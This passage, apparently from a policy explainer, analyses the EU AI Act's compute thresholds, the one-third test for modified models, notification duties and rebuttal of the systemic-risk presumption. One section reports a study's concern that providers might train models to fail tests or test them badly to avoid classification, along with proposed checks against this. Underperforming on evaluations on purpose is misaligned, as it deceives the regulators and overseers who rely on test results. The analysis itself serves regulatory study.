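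The technical record partly supports that account. K2's experiments on the number of experts and V4's compressed attention are architectural improvements that could not have come from copying a chatbot's answers. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks that distillation from Claude is clearly part of K3's success but nowhere near all of it, and that K3's practical performance is about what one would expect for its size.

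Fortune reports that Thinking Machines, an American company, also used another developer's model in this way, generating early post-training data for its Inkling model with Kimi K2.5. It had permission, since Moonshot published K2.5's weights for others to use, whereas the accusations concern closed models and accounts opened under false pretences.

Whoever is right, few if any classifications would change. Only the compute used to generate the American model's answers could count towards a Chinese model's total, and it is small. If the American model had 300 billion active parameters and a Chinese developer collected 100 billion tokens from it, generating them would have taken about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the threshold. Only V4-Pro is close enough to the threshold for that amount to matter.

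## Fine-tuned, merged and distilled versions

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain them and publish the result under a new name. If the change is large enough, whoever made it becomes the provider of the new version. The AI Act does not specify how large the change must be, so the answer comes from the Commission's guidelines.

It is not certain that the Act covers people who modify general-purpose models, and only the Court of Justice can settle the question. Hacker and Holweg note in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that Article 25, which sets out when one company takes over another's duties, mentions changes only to high-risk systems. They still think the Act covers these modifiers, because the original provider often doesn't know about the changes and nobody else would be responsible for them.

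### The one-third test

The European Commission treats a company or person that modifies a model as a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The Commission chose a fraction because training on the same amount of new text takes more compute in a large model than in a small one, and it did not want to discourage people from modifying small models. A modifier who retrains all the parameters therefore reaches the threshold after training on about a third as many tokens as the original developer used.

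The test does not apply to the original provider's own updates, or to those that a contractor makes on its behalf.

The comparison uses cumulative compute for a systemic-risk model, but only the compute that directly updates the parameters for an ordinary model. A firm that retrains an ordinary model with reinforcement learning can therefore leave out the compute used to generate the model's attempts.

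#### When the original figure is unknown

Some developers never publish a compute figure. If the modifier cannot be expected to know it and cannot estimate it either, the Commission replaces the test with a fixed amount:

- 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of 10^25, if the original is a systemic-risk model;
- 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of 10^23, if it is not.

The fixed amounts are nearly always stricter than the real test. If an ordinary model took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a third of that is 2 × 10^24, about 60 times the fixed amount. Modifiers of large ordinary models therefore have good reason to estimate the original compute, which most of them can do from the active parameters and the token count.

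A modifier also needs to know which class the original model is in to apply the fixed amounts. A firm that retrains Mistral Large 2 may not know this, and the two possible thresholds differ by a factor of 100.

The Commission's April 2025 draft was much harsher on people who modify ordinary models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the draft threshold was 3 × 10^21 FLOP whatever the size of the original. A firm fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3 would have reached that after about 14 billion tokens. Under the final test it needs about 4.9 trillion. (Orrick describes the draft test as already relative to the original model, which does not fit these figures.)

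### What the modifier takes on

A firm that passes the test on an ordinary model has duties only for its modification. Its documentation covers what it changed, and its copyright policy and training summary cover the data it added. If the firm is based outside the EU, it needs an authorised representative, unless it qualifies for the open-source exemption.

If a firm's modification of a systemic-risk model meets the test, the modified model is also classed as systemic-risk. The European Commission presumes that it too has high-impact capabilities, so the firm must notify the Commission and meet the Article 55 duties. The Commission limits a modifier's duties to the modification only in its discussion of ordinary models. As artificialintelligenceact.eu noted, the draft did not apply that limit to modifiers in the systemic-risk class. It is hard to see how anyone could test a fine-tune for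 systemic risk without testing the whole model.

A modified version of a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP inherits the original's systemic-risk status because the Commission counts the compute used to train the starting weights towards the modified version's total. It is therefore above the threshold from its first training step. If the Commission designated a model trained with less compute, modified versions would inherit that status only under the guidelines, because the Act contains no presumption about them.

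A modifier that uses less than a third of the original model's training compute takes on no provider obligations. The Commission does not expect the original provider to foresee the effects of heavy modifications, which implies that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones. Meta's risk assessment for Llama 3.1 405B should therefore cover what a small fine-tune can do to the model, such as removing its refusals.

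### A fine-tune of Llama 3.1 405B

Meta used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so a modifier would need to use about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to become a provider. That is more than the systemic-risk threshold for a whole model. Using that much compute would mean training on 5.2 trillion more tokens, which would take about 10 million H100 hours at the rate Meta reported.

Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute than required. Four passes over a billion tokens would take about 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1/1,300 of the required amount. Erben and colleagues estimate that even Meta's own fine-tuning of the model used only about 1/36 of the required amount. Known derivatives fall far short, which leaves Meta as the only provider. In its April 2025 draft, the AI Office similarly assumed that few or no modifications of systemic-risk models reached 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of what this case requires.

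### Rakuten AI 3.0

A national or corporate project that continues training a mixture-of-experts model faces a much lower compute threshold. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so a modifier crosses the threshold at about a third of that, or 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

The Japanese internet company Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026 under an Apache 2.0 licence (Rakuten, 2026). Rakuten calls it Japan's largest high-performance AI model, and the government programme GENIAC paid part of the training cost. In its announcement, Rakuten credits "the best from the open source community" but does not name a base model. The model card lists 671 billion total parameters and 37 billion active ones, the same as DeepSeek-V3, and Coinlive reports that users found the label "deepseek_v3" in the configuration file. This is very good evidence that Rakuten used DeepSeek's architecture. The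 evidence that it also started from DeepSeek's weights is weaker, though that is the most likely explanation.

If Rakuten did build on DeepSeek's model, whether it passes the test depends on how much further training it did, and it has not published a token count or a compute figure. Passing would take about 4.9 trillion tokens, a third of DeepSeek's pre-training. A Japanese-language fine-tune could easily use a tenth of that or less. But reaching the threshold was feasible. It equals about 890,000 GPU hours, which some 240 H800s could supply in the five months between July 2025, when GENIAC selected Rakuten, and December, when the company unveiled the model.

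| What Rakuten did | Provider of the new version | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Used DeepSeek's weights and stayed below a third | Nobody separately | None for Rakuten, even for the Japanese data it added |
| Used DeepSeek's weights and passed a third | Rakuten | Copyright policy and training summary for the added data |
| Trained the same design from scratch | Rakuten | Copyright policy and training summary for all the data |

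The table assumes that the Apache release meets the other open-source conditions. For the models in the last two rows, the duties would have applied from the day of release. V3 is a legacy model, but probably only DeepSeek gets the extra time to comply.

None of the three possibilities would make Rakuten AI 3.0 a systemic-risk model with any plausible amount of training. Starting from V3, Rakuten would have had to train it on about 30 trillion additional tokens, twice as many as DeepSeek used, to reach 10^25 FLOP.

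### A small model distilled from a large one

Suppose a company pre-trains a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, which takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. It then uses Llama 3.1 405B to generate 100 billion tokens of private training data, which takes another 8 × 10^22 FLOP, and trains its model on them. The total is about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, a twelfth of the systemic-risk threshold, because the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train Llama 3.1 405B does not count.

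The student stays outside the systemic-risk class whether the AI Office treats it as a new model or as a modification of its teacher, Llama. Hacker and Holweg rank distillation as the most far-reaching way to customise a model, which supports treating it as a modification. The student would then inherit Llama's class only if its compute exceeded a third of the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train Llama, and its compute is about one-sixteenth of that threshold.

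To make many of the models sold as "distilled", a company takes someone else's small model and trains it on a large model's answers. The company's training compute is then compared with the small model's. If the small model took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, the company becomes a provider at a third of that, 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The compute used to generate the answers doesn't count toward this threshold, because the small model is not a systemic-risk model.

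Hacker and Holweg would go further and presume that a model distilled from one above a threshold has the capabilities the threshold is meant to indicate, unless there is evidence to the contrary. Such evidence would be easy to find for an 8-billion-parameter student. The presumption would have more effect on a student nearly as large as its teacher, which is also the case the guidelines treat most leniently.

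### Crossing 10^25 without becoming a provider

A modifier can also push a model into the systemic-risk class. The model reaches the threshold when its original compute and the added compute together exceed 10^25 FLOP, while the modifier becomes a provider after adding a third of the original compute. A model that was already close to the threshold can therefore cross it before the modifier becomes a provider.

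If the original model took C FLOP to train, a modifier becomes a provider after using C/3 FLOP, and the total reaches 10^25 after the modifier has used 10^25 − C. These amounts are equal when C is 7.5 × 10^24. If C is lower, the modifier is already a provider when the total reaches 10^25, so it must notify the Commission like any other provider. If C is higher, the total can reach 10^25 before the modifier has used enough compute to become a provider.

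| Original model | Compute by the formula (10^24 FLOP) | Addition that makes the modifier a provider | Addition that takes the total to 10^25 | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 6.7 | Provider |
| GLM-5 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 3.2 | Provider |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.8 | 2.6 | 2.2 | Threshold |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, if really below 10^25 | 9.7 | 3.2 | 0.3 | Threshold |

Suppose DeepSeek counted 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for V4-Pro. If an unrelated company trained it on another trillion tokens, the resulting model would be above 10^25 FLOP. Only providers have to notify, and the company would not be one under the one-third test. DeepSeek would not be responsible for the extra training, because the other company did it on its own behalf. The model would meet the condition for the systemic-risk class, but nobody would have the duties that come with it.

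Merging widens the gap between a model's total training compute and the compute its modifier used, because the total includes the compute behind every component, while merging itself uses almost none. Successive modifications could also widen it. If each modifier measures against the version it started from, four companies in a row could each add slightly less than a third to that version's compute and take DeepSeek-V3 past 10^25 FLOP without any of them becoming a provider. This example is contrived, but the Commission has not explained whether earlier modifications count as part of the original model.

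The April 2025 draft closed most of this gap. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary, a separate rule in the draft would have made anyone who modified an ordinary model the provider of a systemic-risk model if the training compute for the original and the modification together exceeded 10^25 FLOP. Hacker and Holweg approved of the rule because it would have stopped companies from avoiding the duties by splitting development between them. The final guidelines omit it without explanation.

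The Commission may have omitted the rule because it thought it unnecessary. Its real test is whether a modification significantly changes the model, and entering the systemic-risk class could itself be such a change. Or it may have decided that a modifier who adds less than a third of the original model's training compute should never face the systemic-risk duties. The second reading fits the text better for V4-Pro, where an addition of 3% can hardly be significant. The first is quite plausible for Qwen2.5-72B, which would need 28% more compute. A company that plans substantial training on a model above 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP should add up the total and, if it exceeds 10^25, ask the AI Office before release whether the duties apply.

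### Criticism of the one-third figure

The compute test misses dangerous changes that take little compute. Hacker and Holweg cite research in which minimal fine-tuning made a model misbehave in unexpected ways. They also describe a company that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech, which would use very little compute and leave the company with no obligations under Article 55.

They accept that a third "may initially seem too high", but would keep it and add a second trigger. Under their proposal, a modifier would also count as a provider if a "consequence scan", a structured check of what could go wrong, reveals major risks from the change. They reject requiring a full evaluation for every fine-tune because many small firms could not carry one out. They were writing about the April draft, but their criticism still applies because the Commission kept the fraction.

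Their scan would catch the hate-speech model. But it would replace a number that a firm can calculate with the firm's own judgement about what counts as a major risk, and the firm has a strong incentive to find none. The one-third figure is only indicative, so under the present rule the AI Office could still argue that a small fine-tune significantly changed a model's systemic risk, but it has given no example of when it would.

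### Measuring the change directly

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), from the Joint Research Centre's collection of outside studies, proposes looking at behaviour instead. It suggests testing the original and modified versions and comparing the results in one of two ways.

They prefer to compare capability profiles. Each model gets a level in each of four cognitive domains, and the distance between the models is the sum of the differences:

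d = |change in domain 1| + … + |change in domain 4|

A fine-tune that raises one domain by two levels and another by one scores 3. The score is a sum rather than the largest single change so that successive modifications in the same direction add up, which would help with the chain of four companies described above.

As an alternative, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest comparing two models' individual answers on multiple-choice tests, using a measure called CAPA. It is 1 when the models always give the same answer with certainty and 0 when they agree only as often as two independent models of the same accuracy would. CAPA detects narrow changes that a profile would miss, but the result depends heavily on the choice of tests. Pacchiardi and colleagues think the broad profile suits the purpose better because the Act defines general-purpose models by the range of tasks they can perform.

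Because testing every modified model is laborious, Pacchiardi and colleagues also considered stand-ins such as cost, compute and the amount of data. Compute is an imperfect stand-in. Quantisation, which stores the weights in fewer bits, involves no training but can still make a model worse. Some fine-tuning methods achieve a given change with much less compute than others, and removing a skill is far easier than adding one. They conclude that setting a compute threshold would require experiments that modify several models by varying amounts, measure how far their profiles move, and check whether compute predicts the movement. They propose no threshold for compute or behaviour because they regard setting one as a policy choice.

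The Commission cites no such experiments for its one-third figure. It calls the figure "primarily forward-looking" because few modifications reach it today, and says it may change the approach as the technology and the market develop.

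## Notifying the Commission

A model that crosses 10^25 FLOP enters the systemic-risk class without a Commission decision, so the Commission relies on the provider to report it. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, requires the provider to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the condition or it becomes known that it will. Two weeks is the outer limit, so a provider that has its figures ready should notify the Commission sooner.

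For now only two things trigger the duty: crossing the compute threshold, and modifying a systemic-risk model heavily enough to pass the one-third test.

### When the two weeks start

A provider must roughly estimate its compute use to reserve the thousands of chips needed for a large training run. According to Recital 112 of the Act, providers can therefore know before training ends whether they will cross the threshold. In its guidelines, the European Commission goes further and wants providers to estimate the cumulative compute before the large pre-training run starts, because they have already allocated the chips by then.

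If the estimate is above the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it is below, the provider must closely monitor the compute it has used and still expects to use, during training and for the rest of the model's lifecycle, and notify the Commission once it knows that the total has crossed or will cross the threshold.

In the Commission's view, notification may be due before training ends if the provider can reasonably foresee that its model is reasonably likely to cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold. The provider's estimate has to include all the compute that counts towards the threshold. A developer that plans 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, followed by the usual fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, should therefore expect to cross the threshold and notify the Commission before training begins.

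Neither the Act nor the guidelines set a date for estimating a model's training compute. But a developer that put off the estimate until the day before the training run would have a poor defence for notifying late, because the AI Office could reasonably argue that the total became known when the company approved the budget for the chips.

### A plan above the threshold

Suppose a developer plans an open-weight model with 60 billion active parameters and 32 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 6 × (60 × 10^9) × (32 × 10^12), or about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, about 3,700 H100s would take 90 days to do this. The dates below are invented.

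| Date | What the developer does | What follows under Article 52 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2027 | Approves the plan and reserves the chips | The two weeks start |
| 25 January 2027 | | Last day to notify |
| 1 March 2027 | Starts pre-training | |
| 18 May 2027 | Passes 27.8 trillion tokens, which is 10^25 FLOP by the formula | The model enters the class |
| 30 May 2027 | Finishes pre-training and begins post-training | |
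| 1 September 2027 | Publishes the weights | |

The Commission learns of the model seven months before anyone can download it. A developer that waited until its chips had performed 10^25 operations would think the deadline was 1 June and notify four months late.

That gives the AI Office time to ask about testing before the weights are beyond recall.

If the run failed at 20 trillion tokens and the developer released the model anyway, training would have used about 7.2 × 10^24 FLOP before post-training, and the model might never meet the threshold. The Commission's instructions include no procedure for withdrawing a notification. It would be sensible to send the AI Office the corrected figure and keep monitoring, since later training could still take the model over the threshold.

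### A plan below it

A second developer plans to use 8 × 10^24 FLOP in total, including post-training, so it does not have to notify the Commission. It publishes the weights under an Apache licence on 1 September 2027 and relies on the open-source exemption, which is available because the model is outside the systemic-risk class.

On 10 January 2028 the developer approves a further round of reinforcement learning that will use 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. This raises the expected total to 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP, so the developer must notify the Commission by 24 January, even though the model will not cross the threshold until the round is four-fifths complete. Once the model crosses it, the developer loses the exemption and must meet the full set of duties.

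Under the lifecycle rule, the weights the developer published in September would seem to belong to a systemic-risk model too, though nobody has changed them. The guidelines do not address this case. The developer could test the old version alongside the new one, and would probably want to anyway, because users can still run the old one.

Small rounds of additional training are easier to miss than one large one. Four updates of 6 × 10^23 FLOP each would take a model from 8 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, though none would look like a major training run to the team doing it. Z.ai's GLM family may have accumulated compute this way. The developer has to keep a running total.

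### Must a developer notify a model it has not released?

This early paperwork faces a legal objection, because the Act's definitions of a provider and of a general-purpose model both depend on whether the model has reached the market. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary prompted by the unreleased OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, argues that these definitions leave open whether duties such as testing and documentation apply to a model still in the laboratory.

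The objection is weaker for notification than for the other duties. Article 52(1) expressly covers a model that has yet to meet the threshold, and recital 112 explains the wording by referring to training still under way. The recital's point about allocating compute in advance would serve little purpose if the words were read as applying only to released models that their providers continue to train, like the second developer's.

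The objection is stronger when the developer has no plan to release the model in the EU. The European Commission's FAQ ties the duty to models "to be placed on the EU market", which would leave out a teacher model that stays in-house, as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth has. Open-weight developers often decide late whether to publish weights, but that doesn't exempt them if they intend to offer the model in Europe through an app or an API. A developer with no plans to offer the model in Europe in any form could wait to notify the Commission, and should count the two weeks from the day it makes such plans.

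### What to send, and where

The Commission asks for two things in particular:

- the amount of compute that triggered the duty, in FLOP and to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25;
- a description of how the provider estimated it, including any approximations it made where precise information was not available.

For the first developer, 1.2 × 10^25 covers only pre-training. If attention and other omitted operations add 13%, as they did for DeepSeek-V3, and post-training takes a fifth of the total, the notification should give about 1.6 × 10^25. The Commission's 30% margin applies to the 1.6 × 10^25 figure.

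A provider must notify the Commission if its model's total compute, before rounding, is above 10^25 FLOP. A model at 1.03 × 10^25 FLOP therefore requires notification, even if the figure is rounded to 1.0 × 10^25.

The provider may attach arguments that its model should not be in the class.

In July 2025 the European Commission told providers to send notifications to a dedicated e-mail address at the AI Office. By April 2026 it required them, on its guidelines page, to use EU SEND, a platform that keeps documents confidential and confirms who sent them. The page also offered technical guidance to download. A month later, the Commission's overview page for providers still gave the e-mail address. EU SEND is the safer choice because the Commission describes it as compulsory, but the e-mail address remains useful for questions.

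An authorised representative can submit the notification for a foreign provider. But the Act doesn't require one until just before the model reaches the EU market, and the notification is usually due months earlier. A foreign developer may therefore have to file the notification itself or appoint a representative sooner than planned.

### If the provider stays silent

A provider cannot delay its duties by failing to notify the Commission. The Commission may designate the model on its own initiative, and the duties still apply from the moment the model met the condition. If the first developer did not notify the Commission, and the Commission designated its model in March 2028, the developer would have owed risk assessment, testing and incident reports since 18 May 2027, and would be ten months in breach.

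Failing to notify is also an offence in itself, subject to the usual maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €50 million, that is 30% of a year's sales. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission has not yet shown how much it would fine a company for notifying late.

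The Commission can fine a provider only through formal proceedings. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page reproduces the rules, which have been in force since 10 August 2026. The provider can see the file and respond in writing to the Commission's preliminary findings. Limitation periods also apply.

The Commission will probably not start with fines. According to an AI Office document summarised in CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Office has mostly relied on technical talks with companies, expects these to intensify after August 2026, and will use its formal powers where talks are not enough. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first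 year, as he says happened under the GDPR. The Commission can also restrict access to a model, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026).

#### How the AI Office could find out

For a model with public weights, the AI Office would mainly lack the number of training tokens, which it can get in a few ways.

According to Mondaq, the Commission can formally request documents showing that a provider complies with Articles 53 and 55. The open-source exemption frees developers of open-weight models from writing the technical documentation, which is where the compute figure belongs. A developer that relies on the exemption may therefore have no document proving that its model is below 10^25 FLOP, and would be wise to record the calculation anyway.

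Engineers, contractors and compliance staff, who know how long a run lasted and how many samples the team discarded, can also report to the AI Office anonymously. Its whistleblower tool accepts reports in any EU language and has an inbox for follow-up questions. Firms that build on a model cannot use their complaints channel for this, because it does not cover the duty to notify.

Testing a model's weights can show what the model can do, which bears on designation, but not how much compute was used to train it. The Joint Research Centre is evaluating Chinese open-weight models on its own hardware, according to LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site relaying a Politico report, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is also testing several. A Commission spokesman described the centre's work as scientific comparison.

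### What is known of notifications so far

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and other confidential information. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published a list or said how many notifications it has received. No developer of an open-weight model seems to have announced that it sent a notification.

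The best clue to the size of the class comes from the requests for information of August 2026. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, said that one group of requests, about safety, went to around ten companies with the most advanced models and another, about copyright and training data, to around 20. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* carries her remarks. (Mondaq's figure of more than 30 for the copyright group may be the total for both.)

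Mätzler is a partner at Prighter, which represents DeepSeek under the GDPR, and writes as a representative of general-purpose AI providers. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, he adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. So the AI Office evidently had a working list of these providers by late August, which it may have compiled from notifications, its earlier talks with companies or its own estimates.

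It is uncertain whether any open-weight developer was on that list. Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic and said several Chinese companies had also received requests, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), but she did not name them or say which questions they got. Moonshot and DeepSeek are obvious candidates for the safety group. Alibaba is another, though its largest model is closed.

If the estimates for Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are right, both developers should have notified the Commission before they started pre-training. Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026, so its deadline passed before the Commission could impose fines. A provider that still has not notified is in breach, and the Commission can presumably now fine it for that. Providers of legacy models probably have until August 2027 to notify, so Meta and xAI may not have done so yet for Llama 3.1 405B and Grok-2.

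## Rebutting the presumption

A provider whose model crosses the 10^25 FLOP threshold can argue in its notification that the model should not be classified as a systemic-risk model. Article 52(2) of the Act allows this only "exceptionally", and the argument must be based on the model's "specific characteristics". If the argument succeeds, only that model is exempted, and the threshold does not change for other models.

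### What the provider has to show

The provider bears the burden of proof. The European Commission doesn't have to show that a model above the threshold is highly capable or dangerous, and Article 52(3) requires it to reject arguments that lack sufficient support and fail to show that the model poses no systemic risk.

The Commission's guidelines describe two lines of argument:

- The model lacks high-impact capabilities. Article 3(65) ties systemic risk to those capabilities, so a model without them cannot pose it.
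- The model has high-impact capabilities but still poses no systemic risk.

For the capability argument, the European Commission asks whether the provider has presented arguments "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. This standard is slightly less strict than the Act's "demonstrate", because a provider can cast doubt on a presumption without disproving it. But the doubt has to be obvious, so a model that trails the leaders on some tests and equals them on others would almost certainly still count as a systemic-risk model.

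### What evidence to send

The Commission wants providers to share whatever they know, when they notify, about the model's current or expected capabilities, including benchmark results. These results can be forecasts, because many notifications are due before training starts. To make a forecast, a developer can train several small versions of the model, measure how their scores rise with compute, and extrapolate to the full-size model.

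The Commission also strongly advises providers to send anything else that affects capability:

- the architecture and the number of parameters;
- the number of training examples, and how the provider selected and processed the data;
- the training techniques;
- the types of input and output, such as text or images;
- the tools the model is expected to use, and its expected context length (how much text it can handle at once).

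Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) warn in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, another outside study published by the Joint Research Centre, that nobody can yet reliably predict capabilities from compute. A developer that notifies before training has only a forecast of its model's capabilities, so it may struggle to raise an obvious doubt about the presumption, even if the finished model turns out to be mediocre.

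Developers normally want high test scores, but a provider trying to rebut the presumption benefits from low ones. Hobbhahn and colleagues consider how a provider might exploit this by training a model to fail particular tests or by deliberately testing it badly. They would forbid training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower scores. They would also let the regulator's result prevail if it got much better performance with the methods the provider claimed to have used. The AI Office can run that check itself when a model's weights are published.

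A test can also understate a model's capabilities by accident. In the trial by Hobbhahn and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last among 33 models, below much weaker ones, because it kept running out of tokens before answering.

### The decision and its effects

Before rejecting a provider's arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and let it respond. The provider can also see its file, apart from other parties' confidential information. These rights come from Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. The Commission gives reasons for its decision, whether it accepts or rejects the arguments.

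Filing a rebuttal does not suspend any duties. If the developer in the earlier example, which notifies on 25 January 2027 and crosses the threshold on 18 May, includes a rebuttal, its duties are not suspended.

| Commission's decision | Systemic-risk duties |
|---|---|
| Accepts on 1 April 2027 | Presumably never begin, as long as the acceptance stands |
| Accepts on 1 October 2027 | Apply from 18 May to 1 October |
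| Rejects, on any date | Apply from 18 May onwards |

The developer plans to publish the weights on 1 September. In the middle row, it would have to test the model and assess its risks before release, and would learn a month later that the model did not count as systemic-risk. A late acceptance would therefore save the developer little work. Neither Article 52 nor the guidelines set a deadline for the Commission's decision.

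A provider whose rebuttal has been accepted must notify the Commission again if it learns that a fact behind the decision has changed or will change substantially, or that the Commission relied on substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading information. The Commission can then reverse its decision. Another round of reinforcement learning could count as a substantial change, and so could a finished model that performs clearly better than forecast. Even without new facts of this kind, the Commission can designate the model under the Annex XIII criteria.

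### How "most advanced" moves

Article 3(64) sets no date for comparing a model with the most advanced ones. In its guidelines, the Commission asks whether the model is among the most advanced "at the time of notification", and it expects the required level to change as capabilities increase.

The level has been rising quickly. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI finds that the best score has gone up by 14 points a year since September 2024. Two of its model pages, Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* and Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*, show what that does to a model's position:

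| Model | Released | Rank at release | Rank in November 2026 | Score | Behind the best score (173) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3rd of 67 | 162nd of 240 | 128 | 45 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2nd of 148 | 61st of 240 | 152 | 21 points |

The Commission has not said how far behind a model can be and still count as one of the most advanced. If the phrase covers only the top few models, Opus 4.5 has lost that status after a year. Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest that the regulator choose a borderline model as the reference and revise the choice every six months, so that older models would stop qualifying as the reference improved.

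If the notification date is used, a developer that notifies before training has its forecast compared with the models of that day. In the example above, the weights come out seven months later, by which time the best score would have risen by about 8 points at the recent rate. Epoch AI found an average gap of about that size between open and closed models in May 2026. A model could therefore match the leaders when its developer notifies and trail them as much as a typical open model does by the time its weights are released.

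Delay makes the presumption easier to rebut. Providers of legacy models can lawfully wait until 2027, but a provider that breaks the rules by notifying a year late would also benefit, because its model would be compared with a frontier about 14 points higher. The Commission would have good reason to remove this advantage, and could do so by judging the model as of the date notification was due. The guidelines do not address late notifications.

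A provider that notified on time has no obvious way to contest its model's classification if the model later falls behind the most capable ones. Article 52(2) lets the provider submit arguments "with its notification", and the reassessment procedure in Article 52(5) covers only models that the Commission has designated. The AI Office might accept a new notification, but the guidelines do not mention one.

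### Capable, but without systemic risk

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* that high capabilities should not be enough for classification, though they concede that Article 51 seems to make them sufficient. They think the Act's purpose and structure also require a systemic risk that is significant and can spread at scale. Otherwise, they argue, the Act would classify any leading model, even one that could not cause such harm because, for example, its guardrails were nearly perfect.

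Article 52(2) supports the view that the presumption can be rebutted, since it lets a provider contest a model's classification "although it meets that requirement". Recital 111 is less helpful, because it treats a model with high-impact capabilities as one that presents systemic risks. Under *Recital 112*, reprinted by Mishcon de Reya, a model above the threshold is only presumed to be a systemic-risk model, which leaves room for rebuttal.

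The Commission accepts that a highly capable model may pose no systemic risk, but it does not treat safeguards that a provider has added or plans to add as a reason to remove a model from the systemic-risk class. In its view, the underlying risk remains and the provider must keep managing it. The safeguards count only towards the provider's duty to reduce risk under Article 55.

#### What this means for open weights

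This rule spares open-weight developers an argument they would probably lose. Meta added safety training to Llama 3.1 405B after pre-training, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* announces the release of both the pre-trained and post-trained versions. Anyone can therefore download the model without its safety training. Meta also released Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens inputs and outputs, but people who run the weights themselves can leave it out.

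Neither open-weight nor closed developers can use their safeguards to rebut the presumption, even though those of closed developers are harder to remove. Once its model is classified as a systemic-risk model, an open-weight developer has to reduce systemic risks under Article 55 with safeguards that users can switch off.

Removing dangerous material from the training data is harder to classify as either evidence about capability or a mitigation. It leaves a gap in the model's knowledge, which is harder for people who download the model to undo than a trained refusal. The Commission lists data selection among the facts relevant to capability, so a developer could cite it in a rebuttal. But the capability argument concerns how advanced the model is overall, and lacking one skill would not make a leading model ordinary. If the developer argued instead that the gap removes the systemic risk,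 the Commission could reply that filtering data is another mitigation.

It is hard to think of an open-weight model whose provider could rebut the presumption by arguing that it has few users and is unlikely to spread. That might be true of a closed model, but published weights can be built into any number of products. The Commission gives no example of a model that would qualify on this ground.

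### Llama 3.1 405B, if Meta notified it today

Meta probably doesn't have to notify the European Commission about Llama 3.1 405B until August 2027. If it did so now, it would surely argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities.

#### The case for keeping it in the class

Meta reports 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for this model, nearly four times the threshold, and the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold. The Commission could add that this is more compute than Epoch AI estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading closed model of early 2025. The presumption is therefore much stronger here than for a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

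The model is no less dangerous now that better ones exist. Its weights are the same as in 2024, more people have had time to build on them, and nobody can withdraw them. Hacker and colleagues use the term "moving target problem" for older models losing their classification although their risks and uses are unchanged.

If the Commission accepted this argument for one model, the same reasoning would also exempt almost every other model from 2024. The Commission would in effect be raising the threshold one decision at a time, whereas the Act provides for changing it by delegated act.

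The best argument for classifying Llama 3.1 405B as a systemic-risk model is that the date for comparing it with other models appears only in the non-binding guidelines. A court could instead judge its capability as of July 2024, when it reached the market. Meta would then fail to rebut the presumption, because only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o ranked above the model on Epoch AI's index at that time, and the better of the two was just 2 points ahead. Meta itself described the model as "close to matching the state-of-the-art".

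#### The case for taking it out

On the Commission's own test, the gap is enormous. Llama 3.1 405B is 45 points behind the best model, and about two-thirds of the models that Epoch AI tracks rank above it. If Meta waited until August 2027, the gap would be about 10 points wider at the recent rate. The individual tests mostly agree:

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 51% | 97% |
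| MATH Level 5 (hard competition mathematics) | 50% | 98% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (harder competition mathematics) | 10% | 100% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 8% | 93% |
| ForecastBench (predicting real events) | 62.3 | 66.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85% | 88% |

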